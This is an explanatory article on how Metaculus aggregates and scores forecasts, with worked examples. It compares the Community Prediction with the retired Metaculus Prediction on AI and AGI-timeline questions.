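# The Metaculus Prediction and the community median on AI questions

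## How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus is a public website where thousands of people forecast future events, such as elections, rocket launches and progress in artificial intelligence. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. It resembles a prediction market, but users enter probabilities instead of trading. Metaculus combines these probabilities into one forecast and scores everyone who took part once the outcome is known. The combined forecast that most visitors see is the Community Prediction, a median of users' latest forecasts that gives more weight to newer ones. Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good track records and then adjusted the result to correct for the crowd's usual errors. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus hoped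 this forecast would be "better than the best of the community".

Most questions are either binary or continuous. A binary question has the answer Yes or No, and a forecaster gives a single probability. A continuous question is about a number or a date, and a forecaster gives a probability distribution, using sliders that can blend up to five curves. Many continuous questions have an open end, which lets forecasters put some probability beyond the displayed range. For example, the range for a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so Metaculus recorded the answer as later than that date. Metaculus' administrators decide each answer, which they call resolving the question. If the facts remain unclear or the wording proves flawed, they void the question and nobody gets a score.

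### The two AGI questions

People who quote a Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person, are nearly always referring to one of two continuous questions. The older is number 3479, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020. The other is number 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened that August with a harder set of tests. Both can stay open until the end of the 22nd century. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

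| | "Weakly general" (3479) | "General" (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a lapsed chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad exam-style benchmark (MMLU) |
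| Mathematics or code | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS, at the first attempt |
| Acting | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions |

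Metaculus' 2023 text of question 3479 requires "a single unified software system", so four specialised programs that each pass one test would not count. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the question, and a vote settles disputes.

These are odd definitions of AGI, and they can be too strict or too loose. *Forecasting AGI*, a forum post on the site's AI forecasts, goes through the criteria for 5121 and concludes that robotics is probably the limiting factor, provided the APPS benchmark does not contain too many errors. An AI could then do every purely intellectual job a human can, and the question would stay open because the AI could not assemble a model car. The post also says a system might pass all four tests but be too weak as an agent to replace remote workers. It calls the question a rough proxy, which seems right.

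In early December 2026, the Community Prediction for the general system was 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus. The latest figure for the weakly general system is from some time between July and October 2026, when Metaculus had a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

Both dates have moved considerably. For the general system, the Metaculus median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, only eleven days earlier than the December 2026 figure. It had moved out to June 2033 by late October 2025 and was still at February 2033 on 20 June 2026, then came back by almost three years in under six months. The weakly general date went from October 2027 to June 2028 and back to September 2027 over roughly the same period. The long-term shift is much larger than these swings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario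 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, reports that the dates under the two sets of Metaculus criteria went from 50 years away to five.

The day and month in these figures deserve little weight because each date is the median of a very wide distribution. In February 2025, the middle half of the distribution for the general system ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond 2199.

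### The Community Prediction, step by step

For a binary question the calculation is short:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each user.
2. Number these forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1.
3. Give forecast number *n* the weight e^√n.
4. Line the forecasts up from the lowest probability to the highest, add up the weights from the bottom, and stop at the forecast where the running total passes half of all the weight. That forecast is the weighted median.

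Suppose five people have forecast, and from oldest to newest they said 10%, 60%, 30%, 40% and 20%. Sorted by size, they look like this:

| Forecast | Place in time | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1st (oldest) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 5th (newest) | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| 30% | 3rd | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| 40% | 4th | 7.4 | 25.1 |
| 60% | 2nd | 4.1 | 29.2 |

Half of 29.2 is 14.6. The running total passes that at 30%, so the Community Prediction is 30%. An unweighted median would also be 30% here.

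The two medians diverge when somebody updates. Suppose the first user returns and changes 10% to 15%. That forecast is now the newest, so its weight rises from 2.7 to 9.4, and the other four each drop back a place. The ordinary median is still 30%, but the weighted median falls to 20%, even though the only change was upward. Newer forecasts get more weight because they are better evidence of what people think today than forecasts their owners may have forgotten. Outliers have very little effect. If the 60% forecast had been 99%, the Community Prediction would have been the same.

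Metaculus gives a rule of thumb that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √N of them have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially. The rule follows from the weights. Among the newest forecasts, each has about e^(−1/(2√N)) times the weight of the next newer one, so the newest *K* forecasts hold roughly 1 − e^(−K/(2√N)) of the total. When *K* = √N, that share is about 40%. With 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 44 hold about two-fifths of the weight, and the newest 60 or so hold half. A few dozen like-minded users who update at around the same time can therefore shift the Community Prediction on a question with nearly two thousand participants, at least until others update. This may account for some of the movement in the AGI dates, though it is impossible to tell from the medians alone whether a handful of active users moved them or many forecasters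 changed their minds.

For continuous questions, Metaculus instead averages everyone's distributions, using the same weights, and takes the median of the combined distribution. So 15 April 2030 is the date that splits the pooled probability in half, not the middle person's best guess. Users who spread their probability over many decades influence it, as do users who name late dates.

Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default. It also hides the prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones.

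### Three scores, two directions

Three scores often appear in comparisons of the two combined forecasts. All three are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

The **Brier score**, used for binary questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25 every time, and picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33 on average, as Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus note in their 2023 analysis of the site's AI questions. They also note that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 30% events happen 30% of the time, does badly on uncertain questions. The expected score on such an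 event is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, not far from 0.25. A mediocre Brier score can therefore mean either poor forecasting or hard questions.

The **CRPS** (continuous ranked probability score) does the same job for numbers and dates. Mühlbacher and colleagues rescale each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and compute

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome being *x* or less, and the second term is 1 if that turned out true and 0 if not. In effect this turns the date question into a long row of binary questions ("by 2027?", "by 2028?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Lower is again better.

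On a question whose range runs from 2025 to 2035, one forecaster might spread probability evenly over all ten years and another only over 2028 to 2032. If the event happens at the start of 2030, the cautious forecaster's CRPS is 0.083 and the bold one's is 0.033, where lower is better. If it happens at the start of 2034, the cautious forecaster scores 0.243 and the bold one 0.333. The bold forecaster is penalized more for being wrong, but the penalty is limited because the CRPS computed this way cannot exceed 1.

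The **log score** has no such limit on the penalty for a bad forecast. For a binary question, it is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 30% forecast scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the answer is Yes and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it is No. For a continuous question, it is the logarithm of the probability *density* at the true value. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this version can be positive because densities can be greater than 1. In the example above, with the range rescaled to 1, the cautious forecaster has a density of 1 everywhere and always scores ln 1 = 0. The bold forecaster has a density of 2.5 between 2028 and 2032, and scores 0.92 if the event comes in 2030. If it comes in 2034, the bold forecaster scores −3.9 with a density of 0.02 there, and minus infinity with no density at all. When the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores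 the forecast as if the question had been a binary one about whether that would happen.

Metaculus reports the log score so that **higher is better**. One reader of the analysis by Mühlbacher and colleagues compared the two combined forecasts on both CRPS and log score, then had to correct the comparison after learning that higher log scores are better. The mistake is easy to make, since *Scoring Rules*, a forum guide, gives "surprisal" as another name for the log score, and surprisal usually means the same quantity with the sign flipped, so that lower is better.

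CRPS evaluates the whole distribution and penalizes extremes lightly. The log score for a date uses only the density the forecast placed on the actual date, which makes it noisier, and it penalizes confident errors heavily. Metaculus based its scoring of users on the log score because it wants good forecasts of what it calls "consequential tail events". If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score comparison is more useful to anyone who cares about rare disasters. But it also means that a slightly overconfident combined forecast can come out ahead on CRPS and behind on log score over the same set of questions.

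### When to take the score

Forecasts can change while a question is open, so scoring them also requires choosing a time or period. The three common choices are the last forecast before the question closes, the forecast at a fixed earlier moment, and an average over the whole time the question is open, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood.

A Brier score can vary greatly depending on when the forecast is evaluated. Suppose a binary question runs for three months and resolves No, and the Community Prediction is 40% for the first month and 10% for the other two. The score two weeks in is 0.4² = 0.16, and the score at closing is 0.1² = 0.01. The average over the question's life is ⅓ × 0.16 + ⅔ × 0.01 = 0.06. Late forecasts score well partly because the news has often settled the question by then, so a Brier score is close to meaningless without its evaluation time. Mühlbacher and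 colleagues used the average over each question's life.

One reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* looked up the Community Prediction's overall Brier score and found 0.092, but the post had reported 0.126. Others in the discussion could not work out what the "evaluated at" settings on Metaculus' track-record page meant, including "all times". A different setting could easily produce a gap of that size, but so could a different set of questions.

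Metaculus calls a score taken at a fixed moment a "spot" score. For question 3479, it set that moment at 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. Whenever the first weakly general system arrives, the spot score will be based on the forecasts a few early users made that weekend, while the life-long average will include every forecast since.

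## How the Metaculus Prediction was computed

Metaculus described the Metaculus Prediction in a few sentences and gave no formula. Its FAQ calls it a "sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user", and an earlier version added that the site had refined the model continually since June 2017. Staff also disclosed that the model extremised its result, meaning it moved the combined probability further from 50%. For example, an 80% forecast might become 89%, and a 20% forecast might become 11%.

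Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre outlined the approach in August 2017, in a reply quoted in Scott Alexander's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Aguirre wrote that with enough people, questions and data, a site can recalibrate its forecasts from past accuracy and "identify the really good predictors". He did not explain how to combine the two methods.

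Outsiders had no more detail. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, call the model "a proprietary algorithm". Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, compares the Metaculus Prediction with a simple statistical model on exchange-rate questions. Lehmann writes in a footnote that Metaculus "chooses to disclose" how its aggregation works, but no formula follows, so the word "not" is probably missing.

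The best chance of finding a formula came when Metaculus opened its code. In *Open Sourcing Metaculus*, its chief executive, Turan (2024), promised the release for the third quarter of that year and invited researchers to test their own aggregation algorithms on the site's data. Metaculus had hesitated partly because forecasters might find flaws in the code and exploit them. The website's code is now on GitHub, and its introduction covers installation and testing but not the Metaculus Prediction. The code itself may or may not contain the formula. Even with the formula, reproducing an old forecast would require the model's settings and every user's track record at the time.

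### Who could see it

According to Lehmann, the Metaculus Prediction was "usually hidden for as long as questions are still open", whereas forecasters could see the community median and quartiles. However, users who had reached a high enough level could spend "tachyons", the site's virtual currency, to unlock the forecast for a question. On at least one occasion, a staff member gave the current figure to someone who asked.

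Lehmann's paper first appeared in December 2023, and the February 2025 version still describes the Metaculus Prediction as hidden, although Metaculus had retired it by then. Since November 2024, users have been able to view it only in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool on the site. It is unclear whether Metaculus ever showed it to everyone before that date. Anyone who quoted "the Metaculus forecast" for AGI in those years was therefore almost certainly quoting the Community Prediction. One advantage of hiding the Metaculus Prediction was that users could not copy it and feed it back into its own inputs.

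### From five forecasts to one

A calculation of this type has to weight the users, pool their forecasts, and then extremise or otherwise recalibrate the result. The five forecasts from the Community Prediction example (10%, 60%, 30%, 40% and 20%, from oldest to newest) illustrate each step below. The weights and the extremising factor are invented, and the formula is not Metaculus' own.

Metaculus based its weights on an internal reputation score. New users started at −0.5, just below the average of zero. Each time a question resolved, Metaculus compared the points a user had earned on it with what other users had earned, and reputation was an average of these results over time. People who joined a question late usually earned fewer points than those who had forecast from the start, so a good late forecast could lower a user's reputation.

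Track records are only useful for weighting forecasts if skill lasts. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with US intelligence funding, provides decent evidence that it does. About 70% of its "superforecasters", the most accurate participants, kept that status the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But weights estimated from past results are noisy, so a plain average often beats a weighted one. On Metaculus' binary questions, combining only the forecasts of the 5 to 30 users with the best reputations almost always did worse than the Community Prediction. Giving everyone some weight, and better forecasters more, seems more promising.

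Suppose the five weights are 0.35, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The user who predicted 10% has the best record, and the user who predicted 60% has the worst.

One common way to pool probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the step from 1% to 0.1% is large on this scale.

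| Forecast | Weight | Log-odds | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (oldest) | 0.35 | −2.20 | −0.769 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 0.20 | −0.85 | −0.169 |
| 40% | 0.10 | −0.41 | −0.041 |
| 20% (newest) | 0.30 | −1.39 | −0.416 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −1.375 |

Log-odds *L* convert back to a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), so −1.375 becomes about 20%. Equal weights would have given 29%, so the weights account for nearly all of the difference from the community median of 30%.

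Extremising multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, −1.375 becomes −2.06, which is about 11%. The two methods therefore combine the same five people's forecasts into 30% and 11%. The 11% forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below about 21%, the midpoint between the two.

Multiplying the log-odds treats 50% as the neutral point, but other baselines are possible. The documentation of MetaculR, a software package for analysing Metaculus data, describes a version that moves forecasts away from a chosen baseline and calls the 50% case "classical extremizing". About 34% of Metaculus' binary questions had resolved Yes by April 2023. With that baseline, the pooled 20% in the example would fall to 15% instead of 11%. The baseline can also change the direction of the adjustment. A forecast of 40% would rise to 43%, whereas the classical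 version lowers it to 35%.

Recalibration is more general than extremising. It adjusts new forecasts to match how often events happened when past forecasts gave them the same probability. Extremising is the right correction if forecasts of 20% came true 11% of the time and forecasts of 80% came true 89% of the time. But Metaculus users have tended to overestimate the chance of a Yes, perhaps because people write questions about striking events that usually don't happen. If 20% forecasts came true 16% of the time and 80% forecasts 75% of the time, subtracting 0.3 from the log-odds would correct both. Extremising would raise the 80% forecasts, which were already too high.

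Metaculus' phrase "calibrate and weight each user" suggests that the model corrected each person's forecasts before pooling them. If the model multiplies everyone's log-odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether it does this before or after averaging. Factors that differ between users can change the result a lot. Suppose the user who said 10% has a history of overconfidence, so the model multiplies that user's log-odds by 0.7 and everyone else's by 1.5. The combined forecast is then 19% instead of 11%.

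### What happens to a date

The simplest way to extremise a date forecast is to treat each possible date as a binary question about whether the event will have happened by then, and multiply the log-odds by 1.5. A 25% chance by some year becomes about 16%, and a 75% chance becomes about 84%. A 50% chance remains 50%, so the median date does not change, but the range around it narrows.

Extremising the community's February 2025 distribution for the first general AI system in this way would lower the chance of the system arriving by October 2026 from 25% to 16% and raise the chance of it arriving by April 2038 from 75% to 84%. The probability beyond 2199 would fall from 1.7% to 0.2%, and the median would remain 4 April 2030.

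Under this model, if the pooling method stays the same, only the weighting can shift the median AGI date. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one giving an 80% chance of AGI before 2030 and the other 30%. With equal weights, the pooled chance is 57%, so the median falls before 2030. If the 30% group has better track records and gets 70% of the weight, the pooled chance drops to 46% and the median moves past 2030. If the 80% group has the better records and gets more weight, the median moves earlier.

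Those track records came from questions with much shorter time horizons. Metaculus was about nine years old when it retired the forecast, so no question that contributed to a user's reputation can have run longer than that. A user could earn a high weight on the AGI questions by forecasting elections and rocket launches well. That skill may well carry over to AGI, but nobody could check whether it did.

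Other methods of adjusting the distribution would move the median. Subtracting 0.3 from the log-odds at every date, to correct a bias towards Yes, would make it later. Raising the probability *density* to the power 1.5 and rescaling it, which is another way to extremise, concentrates probability around the peak. AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so the peak comes before the median and this method makes the median earlier. With a rough log-normal fit to the February 2025 figures, the median would move from 2030 to about 2027. The simplest method leaves the median unchanged, but Metaculus did not disclose how it extremised date forecasts, so the Metaculus Prediction may have used a method that moved it.

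### Should a crowd's forecast be extremised?

The main argument for extremising is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, which is too cautious because neither person has seen all the evidence, and the right extremising factor is 2. If both had found the *same* piece of evidence, 70% would be correct and the right factor would be 1. A factor of 1.5 gives 78%, a compromise for a crowd whose evidence partly overlaps.

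Forecasting teams extremised predictions before they had much theory for doing so. AI Impacts reports that the Good Judgment Project made its official forecasts by combining and extremising its volunteers' predictions. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar call extremising a "historically ad hoc practice" and developed a statistical model to explain why it works.

The argument is weaker on Metaculus because forecasters can see what the others think. Someone who sees a community median of 70% and enters 70% may have no evidence of their own, yet extremising treats that agreement as if it added information. Early on, in the comments on the Slate Star Codex post, Aguirre considered hiding the community forecast until enough people had predicted, and pointed out that a market cannot do this because it always shows a price. Metaculus later introduced a hidden period for new questions, but this doesn't help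 with the AGI questions, which are years old.

Users also had a reason to copy the median on purpose. Under Metaculus' old points system, forecasters generally lost points only if they were both wrong and confident, so they had an incentive to forecast on as many questions as possible. In Sempere and Lawsen's 2021 paper, one of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question "with no thought". Sempere and Lawsen also found that at least one of the top ten users had done worse per question than the Community Prediction.

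For contests that score people relative to the crowd's average Brier score, they prove that copying the average forecast beats not entering, even for someone who knows nothing about the question. The average of the five forecasts in the example is 32%. If the event happens, 32% scores 0.46, while the five people score 0.49 on average (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.10 and 0.13. The copier does better by 0.03 either way. The proof uses the mean and Metaculus uses a median, but the temptation to copy is much the same.

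Sempere and Lawsen argue that copied forecasts make the crowd "sticky", or slow to react to news, because people who copy on many questions rarely return to update them. They are less worried about newcomers who start near the median and make small adjustments, since these may improve the crowd's forecast. The Metaculus Prediction's weighting could also have given copied forecasts more influence, because copying a good crowd forecast should earn an above-average reputation.

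Metaculus has since replaced the points, but copying the Community Prediction still earns a high Baseline score, one of the site's current measures of accuracy. Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user reaffirms it. This helps on short questions, but the AGI questions close so far in the future that a forecast stands for about 18 years before Metaculus withdraws it.

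Competition can also keep forecasters' evidence separate. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who compete on accuracy have a reason to withhold what they know, and Aguirre admitted in 2017 that Metaculus' incentives worked against sharing information. The more forecasters withhold, the stronger the case for extremising. But they probably don't have much private evidence about the date of AGI, since most of them follow the same announcements from AI companies and see the same median. The right extremising factor is therefore probably close to 1.

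A factor that improved forecasts on past questions may not suit new ones. Unless a crowd was perfectly calibrated, some factor would have improved its old forecasts, and the crowd may have changed since then. Metaculus' users were much less underconfident after 2020 than before. A factor of 1.5 that suited an underconfident crowd would turn a well-calibrated crowd's 80% forecasts into overconfident 89% ones.

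## How far the two forecasts differed on AI questions, and which was closer

### The missing AGI dates

Nobody seems to have published both forecasts for the same day on either AGI question, which would be the simplest way to measure the gap. Forum posts and news reports quote the Community Prediction, which was the one most people could see. For example, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the community's date for the weakly general system as January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. The Metaculus Prediction could have been earlier or later than any of these dates by any amount. Old values might still be recoverable through the Aggregation Explorer.

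The closest thing to a published pair of forecasts comes from Metaculus' Ragnarök series, which covers disasters that could kill much of humanity by 2100. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, the series implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population on the Community Prediction and 3.66% on the Metaculus Prediction. The post doesn't date these figures, but *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another forum post, lists track-record-weighted forecasts by cause for 24 September 2023 that add up to exactly 3.66%, so the pair probably dates from around then. AI accounts for 3.39 of the 3.66 percentage points.

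The community's figure was more than three times as high. Extremising alone could produce a gap of this size, since multiplying the log-odds by 1.65 turns 12.16% into about 3.7%. This check is rough because each figure combines several questions. The Metaculus Prediction was also lower on the broader question of whether any catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A reader had put the community's figure at 24%, and a staff member told the reader that the Metaculus Prediction was below the community's figure but above 14%.

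Both gaps are in the direction expected from extremising, away from 50%. We can infer little from them about AGI dates, because a forecaster can expect AGI soon and still think it very unlikely to wipe out humanity. These questions also have an incentive problem, since nobody would be around to lose points after an extinction, and some users joked about entering the lowest probability allowed.

### The May 2023 study

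Accuracy is much better documented. In May 2023, Metaculus published scores for all its resolved questions in four AI categories. The scores cover 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The Brier scores and CRPS below are averages over each question's life. A reader quoted the log scores from the site's track-record page in the discussion of the study.

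| | Binary questions: Brier score (lower is better) | Continuous questions: CRPS (lower is better) | Continuous questions: log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.842 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 | 0.969 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 | |

The uninformed forecast is 50% on every binary question and an even spread over the whole range on every continuous one.

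The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate than the community on binary questions, with a Brier score 12% lower, but less accurate on continuous questions, with a CRPS 7% higher. The community also had the better log score on continuous questions. The difference of 0.127 means that it typically gave about 14% more probability density to the correct answer. Questions about AGI dates are continuous, so the more relevant half of the study favours the community.

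The lead is small, though. Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the study, called the two forecasts "roughly on par" on CRPS. The study tested the forecasts against the uninformed baseline, and on continuous questions the result had less than a 0.1% chance of arising by luck. It did not test the two forecasts against each other, and with 88 questions, a few bad misses could account for a difference of 0.007.

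The questions also covered a mix of topics, from AI capabilities to funding for AI labs, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across these questions does not guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question.

Metaculus was also grading its own forecasts. One reader pointed out the "obvious conflict of interest" and asked for the data and analysis. Mühlbacher referred the reader to the site's data interface and offered to share the code. The conflict matters more for the claim that Metaculus beats chance than for the comparison between its two forecasts. If anything, Metaculus had a reason to favour its own algorithm, but it published a result in which the algorithm did worse than the simpler community median.

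### Why the order reversed on continuous questions

Mühlbacher blamed extremising for most of the gap in log scores. On the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, the community had been overconfident, putting too little probability on the values that occurred. Extremising reduced that probability further, which the log score penalised much more heavily than CRPS did.

The simple method from the previous section extremises the crowd's forecast by multiplying the log-odds at every date by 1.5. This raises the log score by 0.41 if the answer lands exactly on the crowd's median, but lowers it by 1.87 if the answer lands at the crowd's 1st or 99th percentile. One answer at either of those percentiles therefore cancels the gains from four or five answers on the median.

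The explanation is plausible, but the worst questions are weak evidence of overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on them. A 2021 analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon provides better evidence. It used community forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 16 resolved numerical questions about AI, only two had answers inside the middle half of the community's distribution. A well-calibrated crowd would have had about eight there. If the questions were independent, such a crowd would have had about a 0.2% chance of two or fewer.

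Extremising therefore seems to have been the wrong correction for these questions. It would also be wrong for AGI dates if the community's range is already too narrow, but nobody can check that until the AGI questions resolve.

### Binary scores by time before resolution

The advantage on binary questions looks much larger in an earlier set of figures. Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* uses scores taken from the track-record page in March 2023 for the "artificial intelligence" category, at different times before each question resolved. The last column below is calculated from those scores.

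| Time before resolution | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction | Minimum typical gap between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 9 points |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 | 8 points |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 | 14 points |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 | 18 points |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 | 46 points |

The three-year row covers a single question, so its scores give the two forecasts almost exactly. The square root of each score is the forecast's error, which was 0.08 for the Metaculus Prediction (score 0.007) and 0.54 for the community median (score 0.292). If the answer was No, the Metaculus Prediction was at 8% and the community at 54%. If the answer was Yes, they were at 92% and 46%. Either way, the forecasts were about 46 percentage points apart, and the community was slightly on the wrong side of 50%.

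When scores are averaged over several questions, they give only a minimum for the distance between the two forecasts. The square root of an average Brier score is the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight. One year before resolution, it was 0.50 for the community median and 0.33 for the Metaculus Prediction. The typical distance between the two sets of forecasts, measured in the same way, must be at least the difference between their typical errors, so it was at least 18 percentage points.

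The real gap could be much larger. Suppose two questions both resolve No, and one forecast is 10% on the first and 50% on the second, while the other is 50% and 10%. Their average Brier scores are identical, so the calculation gives a minimum of zero, yet they were 40 points apart on both questions. We also can't tell from the scores which forecast was higher without knowing how each question resolved.

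The rows of this table overlap heavily, because a question that was open a year before it resolved can appear in the first four. The five rows are therefore closer to one repeated result than to five separate ones. Thirteen questions is also very few, and a handful of bad community forecasts could explain most of the one-year gap.

The Metaculus Prediction had a better Brier score a year ahead (0.107) than at resolution (0.128), although forecasts normally get worse further from the outcome, as the community's did. Part of the reason for the better year-ahead score could be that the two scores cover different sets of questions. Grilo noted that longer-running questions on Metaculus more often resolve No, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. But the community forecast the same questions and did worse on them.

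Hindsight is another possible explanation. Metaculus kept changing its algorithm, and if it recalculated old forecasts with a newer version, those forecasts would have drawn on later data. There is some evidence that it did not recalculate all of them, though it may have recalculated some. Metaculus separately listed forecasts recomputed with later data, and these scored better in the category (0.146, against 0.168 for the Metaculus Prediction).

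### Two analyses that fit together badly

Averaged over each question's life, the scores in Grilo's category were 0.168 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.237 for the community, a gap of 0.069. In the May study of 64 questions, which should have included this category, the gap was 0.025. By the calculation above, the typical difference between the two forecasts was at least 3 points in the May study and at least 8 in Grilo's category.

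These two gaps are hard to reconcile. An average gap of 0.025 over 64 questions adds up to 1.6, and a gap of 0.069 per question would reach that total in about 23 questions. Grilo's category had 46 questions at resolution. If all 46 were in the study, the community median must have done better on the other 18, with an average Brier score of about 0.13 against 0.22 for the Metaculus Prediction.

That could have happened, but it is hard to see where such bad results would have come from, because Grilo also found a score of 0.149 for the Metaculus Prediction in a neighbouring category, "AI and machine learning". Metaculus may have changed the stored forecasts or the set of questions between March and May, or the two analyses may have counted questions differently. The May figure is safer to quote because it covers more questions. The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate on binary AI questions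 in both analyses, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

### Was the community "near chance" on AI?

Grilo's post started a dispute by describing the Community Prediction's AI forecasts as close to random. They scored 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% on every question would score. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset of its AI questions and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. Calling the subset small is an exaggeration if it had 46 of the 64 questions. Grilo had also told readers that other AI categories existed.

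Metaculus also argued that AI questions are hard. It simulated the questions' outcomes many times, assuming every community probability was exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the runs had a Brier score worse than 0.207, the community's actual score. The community did somewhat worse than its own probabilities implied, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The community may have been well calibrated, but well-calibrated forecasts can still be near chance. Its Brier score of 0.207 is some evidence against that, since it is 17% lower than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

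A tougher baseline is to predict 36.5% on every question, the share of binary questions in Grilo's category that resolved Yes. This would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. Nobody could have known the exact percentage in advance, but a forecaster could have guessed that most questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" resolve No.

The community's scores six months, one year and three years before resolution were 0.240, 0.254 and 0.292, so its early forecasts were about as accurate as always answering 50%, or worse. The sample is tiny, but these scores matter more than the ones at resolution to anyone using Metaculus to plan ahead.

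The funder Open Philanthropy (2023) summarised the exchange in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describing the scores in Metaculus' study as significantly better than chance but only marginally better than Grilo had claimed. It also analysed a tournament of 111 AI questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. That analysis mostly scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, so it adds little to the comparison with the community median.

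The community's binary AI forecasts from six months or more ahead can fairly be called "near chance", though the evidence is thin. That description doesn't fit the Metaculus Prediction, which did comfortably better than a 50% forecast in both analyses. It also doesn't fit the community's continuous forecasts, which had a CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for an even spread (lower is better). However, an even spread is fairly easy to beat, because question writers often choose ranges much wider than the plausible answers.

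### Too early or too late?

A crowd can score reasonably well and still be biased in one direction. Dillon's 2021 analysis examined whether the community expected AI progress too soon. It used 64 resolved questions, which were not the same set as the 64 binary questions in the 2023 study, and found that the answer depended on the type of question.

On 41 binary questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. But AI progress affects many questions at once, so a single slow year could have produced the whole shortfall. On the numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in eight.

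Date questions are the most similar to the AGI questions and the hardest to interpret. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than the community's median. This doesn't by itself show that the community was too cautious, because questions about early events resolve first, while those about late events stay open for years. Dillon therefore also included the open questions, and found that the community had given 11 of all 41 date questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Its probabilities implied that at least five or six of those 11 would have resolved, and four had. This is weak evidence that the community expected progress too soon, and Dillon suspected that one of the open questions should already have resolved.

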